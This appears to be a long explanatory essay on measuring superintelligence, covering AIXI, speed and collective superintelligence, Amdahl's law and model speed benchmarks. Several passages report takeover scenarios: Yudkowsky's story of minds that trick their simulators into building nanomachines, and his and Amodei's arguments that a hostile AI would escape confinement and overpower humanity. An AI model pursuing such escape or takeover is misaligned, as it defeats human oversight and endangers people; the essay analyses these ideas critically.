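Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and considers simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates these probabilities, dropping the environments that the observation rules out. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the step with the highest expected long-run reward. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence that runs through AGI and ASI.

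AIXI has the highest average performance over all environments, but in some of them it does worse than a less intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Players who say yes get the note, and players who say no lose it. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time. But the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck.

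Neither AIXI nor the score is computable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so nobody can calculate the weights exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that the score is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and offer a version that a computer can estimate. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the amount that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly as their intelligence rises steadily.

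The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program's length depends on the language that machine uses, so *K* has no definite value until someone picks a machine. Suppose the reference machine in the toy world had a built-in instruction for chess. Chess might then have a complexity of 1, and pressing the same button a complexity of 3. The learner's score would fall to about 0.41 and the chess program's would rise to about 0.54, reversing their order although neither agent has changed.

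Changing the reference machine alters every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can imitate another by running a translation program of fixed length. Mathematicians can often ignore this difference, but in the Legg–Hutter score each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter proved that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. The machine in the proof gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently withholds reward from any agent that departs from the chosen behaviour. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Such machines are deliberately perverse, and most researchers would reject them as unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural one. *Ethical Artificial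 Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states, which would at least prevent people from choosing a machine to suit their favourite agent.

Another possible remedy, mentioned by Genewein and colleagues, is to count only tasks of current or future human interest. This would make the score more relevant to the world people live in, but it would also make people the judges of what counts, which Legg and Hutter's definition was meant to avoid.

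### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence has no single scale. He says people picture it like loudness, with a mouse at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end and a superintelligence louder still. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that can vary separately, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but does poorly at other kinds of thinking. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

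His premise is widely accepted. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also describes human cognition as many distinct abilities, but still compares machines with a well-educated adult. Some comparisons are possible even when intelligence has many dimensions. "Smarter than humans" can mean at least as good as humans on every dimension and better on some. Such a system is better overall by any reasonable standard, because every way of weighting the dimensions gives the same order.

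The reply works only for a limited list of abilities. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every one and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the weaker agent's choice and punishes the other's. A claim that a machine is better at everything therefore has to mean everything on some list, such as the tasks people care about.

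The ranking also fails if there is even one exception. Most definitions of superintelligence require superiority in "virtually all" or "practically every" domain, so the machine might be worse than people in the few that remain. Someone then has to judge that those few matter less than the rest. This is usually easy, since hardly anyone would refuse to call a machine superintelligent because a squirrel was better at finding acorns, but the reply was supposed to make weighting the domains unnecessary.

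Even without exceptions, the reply shows only that a machine is smarter than people, not by how much. A machine that writes programs a thousand times faster than a person and learns languages twice as fast is better at both, but its overall lead could be almost anything between twofold and a thousandfold, depending on how much each ability counts. Kelly's objection therefore defeats most attempts to say how many times smarter than people a machine could be, but not the claim that it could be smarter.

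He also predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. His examples in 2017 were calculators and search engines, each of which surpassed people in one respect. His argument looks weaker now that a single general model can prove theorems, write software and answer questions about almost any subject, often better than specialists can. But today's models do have the lopsided abilities he described.

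### The uneven abilities of current models

A Google team led by Oran Kelly measured this unevenness in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote tasks that most people find easy and that at least one leading model had failed. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a task only if at least three out of four people solved it. The final test has 136 tasks, each in four slightly different versions, for a total of 544 prompts.

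The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. To measure reliability, the researchers required a model to be right on all four tries at each of a task's four versions, or sixteen answers in all, and the same five models averaged 86%. Individual people tried only the original version of a task, once each, and were right 91% of the time. The best models did slightly better than a typical person on one try, even on tasks chosen to expose models' weaknesses. Because people did not have to give sixteen answers, the study does not establish that they are more reliable than the models.

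The types of task that were hard for people tended to be easier for models, and vice versa. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on tasks involving pictures, while models were nearly perfect at mathematics and did worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Of these categories, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Only the order of difficulty can be compared between the two groups, because the researchers had selected the tasks because they made models fail.

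More thinking helped with some abilities far more than others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model reasoned at high effort instead of low, its reliability score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A single number for the gain in intelligence would hide this difference.

The unevenness in models' abilities may not last. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% for reliability on visual tasks, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. If later models close the remaining gaps, they may surpass people on every ability anyone thinks to list. For now, whether a leading model is smarter than a given person depends on how much weight one gives each ability.

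### The case against human yardsticks

Some researchers would rather stop measuring machines against people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is much more specialised than people realise. Evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and they think their intelligence is general because they rarely notice what they cannot do. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary computers can now easily be programmed to play far better than he does. By that standard, all humans are bad at chess, including Carlsen.

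The example shows a weakness in any scale based on differences between people. The gap between Carlsen and a club player seems enormous to both of them, but it may be a small part of the range of possible chess ability. In other fields, people may already be close to the best possible performance. A target set by multiplying the gap between two humans by a fixed number could therefore be easy to reach in one field and impossible in another.

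Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they would measure by how quickly a system learns new skills. Time has a true zero, so "learns chess ten times faster" has a clear meaning. But their definition requires the system to become able to "exceed humans at any task humans can do", so it keeps the comparison with humans that they criticise. The definition also covers useful tasks that people cannot do, although they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

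Comparisons with humans also have a purpose that the chess example does not cover. People who worry about losing control of a machine want to know whether it can outwit them. That depends on how its abilities compare with theirs, however poor both are by some absolute standard, so they need a comparison with humans even if they learn little from it about intelligence in general.

Measuring how fast systems learn does not put them on a single scale either. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and surgery in a year, while another learns each in a month. The first learns chess faster but surgery more slowly. To say which is more intelligent, someone still has to decide how much each skill matters.

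## A human mind run faster

The simplest superintelligence to describe is a copied human brain that runs faster than the original. It has the same thoughts in the same order, mistakes included, but in less time. A copy running at a thousand times normal speed would need 36 seconds to solve a problem that would have taken the person ten hours. It would also give up after about 44 minutes on a problem that the person would have abandoned after a month.

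### Weak superhumanity and speed superintelligence

Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" in 1993. He thought strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed, the rate at which a computer carries out its basic steps. In 1998 Bostrom used "weak superintelligence" for a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed, and "strong superintelligence" for a mind that was also better in quality. He added that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

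The word "weak" can mislead. A mind that did a year's thinking every hour would be only weakly superhuman, but it would probably have a large advantage over a person in a negotiation.

Bostrom's 2014 book replaced the label with "speed superintelligence", meaning a system that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, specifies a "typical" human mind. The choice of mind matters because fast copies of a typical person and of a leading physicist would both be speed superintelligences, but nobody should expect them to do equally good physics.

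### Neurons and transistors

People usually argue that such speeds are possible by comparing the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. A neuron signals to other neurons by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the top firing rate at a hundred times a second, and other common estimates run to a few hundred. A transistor, one of the tiny electronic switches that make up a computer, can turn on and off billions of times a second. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's version, in which electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons.

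However, one switch of a transistor does much less than one spike of a neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a crude model in which every neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuits compute which neurons will fire next. Such a device could run at the full speed of its transistors. But real spikes vary in strength and shape, and a machine with all its rules fixed in its wiring could not learn.

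They therefore allow 1,000 switches for each spike, and assume that every switch has to wait for the one before. With a billion switches a second, the arithmetic is:

1,000,000,000 switches a second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 1,000,000 spikes a second

1,000,000 spikes a second ÷ 100 spikes a second in a neuron = 10,000

The machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person. If neurons fire 300 times a second, the factor falls to about 3,300, but a chip that switches three billion times a second brings it back to 10,000. Only switches that happen one after another affect this factor. The machine might also need hundreds of transistors working in parallel to represent each neuron, which would make it bigger but not slower.

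### What the hardware argument leaves out

A neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons before it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this step out of their calculation, and note that scientists have not agreed how many transistors it would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further switches in series, because brains tend to work in parallel.

If the step needed 2,000 switches instead of 1,000, the factor would halve to 5,000. If it needed 100,000, the machine would still think a hundred times faster than a person. The argument can therefore hold even if its assumption about neurons is far off.

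Memory is a bigger difficulty on ordinary computers. The argument is based on circuits built specially for a particular brain, whereas an ordinary computer keeps a description of the brain in memory and fetches pieces of it as needed. Each fetch from main memory takes very roughly a hundred billionths of a second, long enough for a transistor to switch a hundred times. If each spike required a thousand fetches in series instead of a thousand switches, the speedup would fall from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

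Faster thinking also leaves less time for signals to cross the machine. Electronic signals are about two million times faster than nerve signals, according to *Superintelligence 5*. A machine that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain can therefore be about 200 times as long before its signal delays, relative to its speed, exceed those in a brain. A brain is about 15 centimetres long, so the limit is around 30 metres. At a million times human speed, the limit is about 30 centimetres.

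Running a mind faster also takes more hardware and electricity. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations a second is for a brain at normal speed, so a brain running 10,000 times faster would need 10^21. An AI chip of the early 2020s performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and draws about a kilowatt. At that rate, a normal-speed mind would need a hundred chips, and the faster one would need a million chips and a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A million chips would also fill a building much wider than 30 metres, although designers could put the parts that exchange the most signals close together.

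Moravec's lower estimate of 10^14 operations a second would cut the requirement to a thousand chips and a megawatt, which a company could easily afford. The cost of a fast mind depends mainly on which estimate is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that physics allows minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, but their calculation is much less useful for estimating how fast a copied brain would run on existing hardware.

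### A day that lasts 27 years

A mind running 10,000 times faster than normal would do 10,000 hours of thinking in one hour, or about 1.1 years' worth. In one day, it would do about 27 years' worth.

| Time outside | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One hour | 6 weeks | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| One day | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |

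A person who works 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, for 40 years works 76,800 hours. The fast mind could get through that career in less than eight hours. If it copied a human mind so closely that it still needed sleep, a night's rest would take about three seconds.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's best-known description of a sped-up human mind. At 10,000 times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right. A book that normally takes eight hours to read would take 2.9 seconds at the first speed, and an eight-hour working day at the second would equal a little over 900 years.

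Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches descend "over the course of several hours". He exaggerates, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would seem like 75 minutes to the fast mind. The cup would have to fall nearly six metres for the drop to seem to last three hours.

Conversation would be very tedious, because someone speaking at 150 words a minute would take more than an hour of the fast mind's time to say each word. Ordinary computers would not speed up with the mind using them, so a one-minute calculation would seem to take a week. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two ways of coping, being very small or being virtual. Small bodies can move and react more quickly, and a simulated world could run at the same speed as the mind.

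The 27 years would also be lonely unless other minds ran at the same speed. Few people could still do good work after decades with a library and no one to talk to, and a faithful copy would presumably have the same trouble. A single fast mind is therefore more like a great scholar alone on a desert island than one with a long career, which is a good reason to run several such minds together.

### What stays slow

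Making one part of a job faster helps only as much as that part matters. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and it applies equally to projects that combine thinking with other work. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let *s* be how many times faster the thinking becomes. If the project used to take one unit of time, the thinking now takes *p*/*s* and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. Amdahl's law follows:

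total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and becomes 10,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.00009), or just under 10. The rest of the work, which is no faster than before, now takes up nearly all the time.

| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
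|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 | 999 |

On the 90% project, a tenfold increase in speed provides more than half of the maximum possible benefit. Going from 10,000 to a million times human speed makes almost no difference.

A mathematical proof is close to the best case for a faster mind, because almost all the work is thinking. Suppose a mathematician works on a proof for 2,000 hours, about a working year, and spends 1,998 of them thinking and two waiting for a colleague to answer a question. A copy running at 10,000 times normal speed does the thinking in 12 minutes but still waits two hours for the answer, so it finishes about 900 times sooner. If a journal's referees then take a year to check the proof, the whole project still takes a year and a couple of hours, instead of two years. Writing the proof in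 a form that a computer can check avoids the wait for referees, but the checking program runs no faster than before.

A drug trial is close to the worst case. Suppose it lasts four years, with one year spent on design and analysis and three on recruiting patients, treating them and waiting for outcomes. The fast mind does the year of design and analysis in 53 minutes, but the other three years are unchanged. The whole trial therefore runs only 1.33 times as fast, and the mind experiences the three years as 30,000.

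In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. He may have been right, but if that limit were removed, others would still constrain progress. If thinking accounted for 90% of the time progress takes, infinitely fast thinking would make progress ten times faster. That would still be an enormous change, since a century's progress would take ten years.

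Amdahl's law limits how much faster a given series of steps can go, but it does not limit how much time a fast mind could save by finding a different series. Before the drug trial began, the mind could spend a hundred years of its own time deciding which drug to test, and the patients would wait less than four days. If it chose well, it might avoid a failed trial and save years, although experiments would still set limits of their own. The computer scientist John Gustafson made the related point in 1988 that people with more powerful computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

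### How fast current models are

AI companies often advertise speed in tokens per second. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second on its *LLM Leaderboard*, Gemini 4 Carbon at 83, GPT-6 Astra at 79 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65. At three-quarters of a word per token, these speeds are about 2,900 to 4,400 words a minute, or 20 to 30 times as fast as people talk. A model would need to produce about 33,000 tokens a second to be 10,000 times as fast as people talk.

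The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, produced 1,663 tokens a second. The next fastest, K2 Horizon 375B, produced 681 but scored only 18 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Small models can be fast because they do less computation for each token, so one model's token may take far less computation than another's.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the index, but that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At the same speed of 80 tokens a second, Astra would have needed under six minutes per task and Fable over sixteen.

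The same model can think for very different lengths of time at similar token speeds. Claude Opus 5.5 has a setting for how much it reasons before it answers. On the lowest setting, it produced 80 tokens a second, began its answer after 5 seconds and scored 35. On the highest, it produced tokens faster, at 97 a second, but began its answer after 644 seconds and scored 58.

Definitions of tokens per second vary. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* divides the number of tokens by the total time a request takes, including the wait for the first token. A listing from Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second rather than 79, and including the wait probably explains most of the difference.

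Time per task is a better measure. The late November edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists 41.5 minutes for Claude Fable 5.2, 23.6 for Gemini 4 Neon and 14.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures count only the time the model takes to produce its output. Fable 5.2, the slowest of the three, had the highest score.

Comparing these times with human speed would require timing people on the same tasks. A model that finishes a task in 41.5 minutes is 58 times as fast as a person who needs a 40-hour week, but only 1.4 times as fast as a person who needs an hour. For a model that finishes in 14.1 minutes, the figures are 170 and 4.3. Neither comparison would isolate speed, because a model is not a copy of the person and may succeed or fail for different reasons.

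Companies can sell extra speed, within limits. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and providers save money by handling many requests with each read. Handling fewer at once makes each answer faster but more expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token.

Some recent gains in speed have come from outside the models. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for a typical task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rewrote parts of the software that connects its models to those programs. On another test, Mind2Web, the new model and the new software together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

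## Many expert minds working together at high speed

In the accelerated-experts thought experiment, a fast mind works with others. The experiment starts with a single expert and adds other fields, many copies, cooperation and finally speed. Each addition helps with a different kind of work.

### Building the group step by step

Suppose a government wants to prepare for a new virus and has one software virologist that thinks at normal human speed. The virologist can study the virus and suggest vaccine targets, but cannot design the factory to make the vaccine or draft the emergency law.

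Adding one expert in every other field supplies the missing knowledge and allows unusual combinations of expertise. A thousand fields make 499,500 pairs, and for many of those pairs, probably nobody alive has mastered both fields. But one virologist still has to do all the group's virology.

Copies of an expert can work in parallel, so ten thousand copies of a virologist can assess ten thousand possible vaccines in the time the original takes to assess one. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* calls this aggregation and gives the example of a large accounting firm. Aggregation gets more work done, but no copy can answer a question that the original could not.

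Cooperation lets the experts work on one large problem instead of many small ones. When the virologists find that the vaccine must stay frozen, they tell the factory's designers, who add freezers. Without such exchanges, the group might build a factory that could not store the vaccine. But cooperation takes time. Fifty million experts form about 1.25 quadrillion pairs, and almost none of those pairs could ever talk directly. The experts would need managers, summaries and agreed standards, as large companies do.

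Faster thinking shortens reasoning that must be done one step at a time, which adding colleagues cannot do. It also shortens meetings, as long as everyone present thinks at about the same speed. Distance matters more to faster minds because signal delays seem longer to them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom points out that if minds ran a million times faster than people, a signal crossing the globe would seem to them to take about as long as a flight does to a human passenger. He expects such minds to move into the same building if they need to work together. At ten times human speed, the delay would seem to last less than a second.

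### Amodei's country of geniuses

The best-known version is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and work on its own for weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, and some groups might have extra training for particular tasks.

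Amodei based the speed on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Larger models tended to be slower, but he thought better chips had roughly made up for this.

Amodei used the picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to argue that AI could do enormous good within five to ten years, especially in biology. He estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or see inside cells, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. To Amodei, delays like this suggested that biology was short of ideas, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times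 as often. He also warned that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit what AI could do, particularly at first.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei used the same picture to argue that AI was dangerous. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. This country could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries could take. A national security adviser would have to worry that the country might be hostile, that terrorists might hire its people, or that a dictator might control it. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for others to adapt.

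Amodei says that the analogy "is not perfect", because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. He does not discuss whether comparing the AI to 50 million very able people describes its abilities well. The tenfold speed looks cautious, since he says in the same passage that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

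Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he predicted that AI companies would soon be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, perhaps by 2027. His calculation started with the number of AI chips he expected to exist, which was in the tens of millions. Renting each chip would cost about a dollar an hour, and at the prices of 2024 a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model. With 30 million chips, the total comes to:

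30,000,000 chips × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

Aschenbrenner assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

1 trillion tokens an hour ÷ 6,000 tokens per person per hour ≈ 170 million people

He rounded this up to 200 million, then set aside half the chips for experiments. He based his estimate of the rate of human thought on people's inner monologue and called it an order-of-magnitude guess. If people instead think at the equivalent of 1,000 tokens a minute, the same chips would replace only 10 million researchers.

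He also suggested running fewer copies at a higher speed. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated that one copy running *k*² times faster can replace *k*³ slower ones. With *k* = 5, one copy at 25 times the original speed replaces 125 copies. Aschenbrenner assumed that the copies already ran at about five times human speed and concluded that a million of them could run at about 100 times human speed.

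This conclusion appears to include the original speed twice. The figure of 100 million measures total output, so if each copy already thinks five times as fast as a person, there are only 20 million copies. The trade would then leave 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, with the combined output of 20 million people. Whichever starting number is right, making the copies 25 times faster on a fixed set of chips cuts their total output to a fifth.

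Aschenbrenner wanted to show that human-level AI could lead to superintelligence within about a year, because the copies would work on improving AI. He expected a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. The copies would need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and he considered this the most important bottleneck. His friend James Bradbury had pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already worked on machine learning but contributed little to the leading models, arguably because they lacked computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that most of those academics had worked on the wrong problems.

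### Yudkowsky's fast civilisation

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Over about seven weeks, the flickers spell out 4,194,304 bits that form a picture. Physicists and cryptographers study it for ten years until the next picture arrives. By the third picture, they have worked out much of the physics of the universe that the message comes from.

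The senders are slow and rather stupid aliens in that universe, who are running a simulation of the human one. Eventually the humans trick them, get access to their internet and have one of them mix some chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are about 60 billion times faster. At that speed, the ten years between pictures would be about five milliseconds for the aliens.

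Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He argues that a civilisation with ten years to study each frame of a falling apple would think of general relativity, so a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of it by the third frame, though only as one hypothesis under consideration and perhaps not the leading one. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but thinks the people in his story are nowhere near it. The story illustrates his claim about evidence but does not test it, because he decides what its physicists discover.

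In March 2023 Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a TIME article. He explained that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems because he thought it asked for too little. He urged readers to imagine a hostile AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", rather than as a bookish thinker sending nasty emails. He argued that such an AI would not stay confined to computers and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. He conceded that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen at which level of ability, and that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves.

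| Version | Minds | Ability | Speed relative to people | What the author argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A whole civilisation | Average IQ of 140 | About 60 billion times | People learn far less from evidence than they could |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | An alien civilisation | Unspecified | Millions of times | Humanity would lose to a hostile AI |
| Amodei, 2024 | Millions of copies | Above a Nobel laureate in most fields | 10 to 100 times | AI could bring huge benefits within a decade |
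| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Equivalent of 100 million people | At least that of an expert AI researcher | At first about 5 times, later 100 | Superintelligence could soon follow human-level AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | 50 million | Above any Nobel laureate | 10 times | Governments should treat powerful AI as a security threat |

The speeds in the table differ by a factor of billions, so people who compare superintelligence to a civilisation of fast experts may have very different machines in mind.

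### Half a billion expert-years in a year

Amodei's 2026 figures are the easiest to compare with the real world:

50,000,000 experts × 10 = 500,000,000 expert-years of thinking a year

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows around 4% a year, which would bring the number to about 12 million by 2026. The country of geniuses would therefore do about 40 times as much thinking as all the world's researchers.

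This assumes that the geniuses keep human working hours. A person who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 hours a year, while a program can run for all 8,760. If they never rested, the 50 million would do about 2.3 billion working years of thinking in a year, nearly 200 times as much as the world's researchers.

Neither ratio accounts for ability. Fewer than 700 people have ever won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine, and each of the 50 million is supposed to be more capable than any of these winners.

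Even without the extra hours, the country would take about three and a half hours to do 200,000 person-years of work, the smaller of the efforts that meet Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence. But that is only a count of hours, and a problem that needed ten years of steps, each depending on the one before, would still take the country a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly such a group could grow. They expect the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability to rise about 25-fold a year, because each year the systems need a tenth as much computing power and 2.5 times as much is available. If AI systems one day did as much research as all human researchers, at that rate they would be doing 40 times as much about 14 months later. Genewein and colleagues assume tenfold yearly growth, at which the same increase would take about 19 months.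 Both estimates depend on recent trends continuing.

### Collective superintelligence and the tasks that divide

Bostrom calls a very powerful group of this kind a collective superintelligence. He defines it as a system of many smaller intellects that together do far better than any existing thinking system across a wide range of general fields. A group can improve by gaining members, gaining better members or organising them better, but in Bostrom's view neither a 50% rise in the world's population nor a better format for academic conferences would come close to meeting this definition.

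Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the early twenty-first century, and a different baseline would change what qualifies. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago. Bostrom suggests that humanity today might be close to a collective superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

His main example is MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications and a million times as many people. If a scientist as good as Newton or Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. He expects new ideas and technologies to appear there very quickly.

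A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted this, arguing that the world may have a thousand times as many trained composers as it did in the eighteenth century, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. People in a field can pay attention to only so much work, the commenter argued, so most of what extra people produce goes unread. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries, and a third said that people remember places like ancient Athens because they happened to produce a genius. The discussion did not settle which explanation matters most. If attention is the main limit, a country of geniuses would need a good way to find its best ideas.

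According to Bostrom, a group is most useful for work that splits into parts that people can do at the same time and check separately. For example, engineers can design different components of a space shuttle, and a hamburger chain can open restaurants run by different staff. Researchers can also divide up the testing of ten thousand possible vaccines, because no test depends on the results of the others.

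The work of writing a great novel is hard to divide among many people. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. Judging whether a scene in the last volume works requires knowing what the first volume led the reader to expect. Other problems with many interlocking parts are hard to divide for the same reason.

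Amodei's country is far smaller than MegaEarth by headcount alone. It does 40 or 200 times as much thinking as the world's researchers, whereas MegaEarth is a millionfold increase. Whether Amodei's country counts as a collective superintelligence probably depends on how able its members are and how well they work together. A collective superintelligence would not have to be wise. Bostrom describes an organisation that can invent almost any technology but neglects the risk of a catastrophe, grows explosively for a short time and then collapses.

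### Why a million copies may be worth five opinions

Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a brilliant AI researcher then at OpenAI. The copies would be less useful than 100 million different people as able as Radford, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Different people's mistakes tend to vary, so they partly cancel out when the group compares its answers.

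Suppose that *n* minds each estimate how many doses a vaccine factory will produce. The error in each estimate has the same variance, σ², a measure of how widely the errors are spread. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two minds. If *r* is 0, one mind's error says nothing about another's, and if *r* is 1, everyone makes exactly the same error. The variance of the average estimate is:

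(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *m* minds made unrelated errors, their average would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent estimates the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For a million copies with a correlation of 0.2:

1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.2) ≈ 5

| Number of minds | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
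| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The average of a group's estimates is never more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent estimates, however large the group, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors. Averaging cancels the errors unique to each mind but not the errors they share. If a single copy is typically wrong by 10%, the average of a million copies with a correlation of 0.2 is typically wrong by about 4.5%, compared with 0.01% for a million independent minds.

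The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Human experts also share mistakes, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. But if the correlation among a hundred varied people were 0.05, their average would be as accurate as the average of about 17 independent estimates, more than three times the equivalent number for the million copies.

The formula applies when everyone answers the same question and the group averages the results, but not when the copies divide up the work. If a million copies each try a different key to a code, thinking alike does not make them less effective. The group is weakest on judgements that nobody can check, such as which line of research to fund or whether a plan is safe.

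A company could lower the correlation by training the copies on different material, or by giving them different evidence and keeping them apart until each had reached an answer. Amodei's specialised groups would help if their training also changed how they think. But minds that differ more will probably misunderstand each other more often, so they would lose some of the ease of working with a copy of oneself.

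### What digital minds can do that human experts cannot

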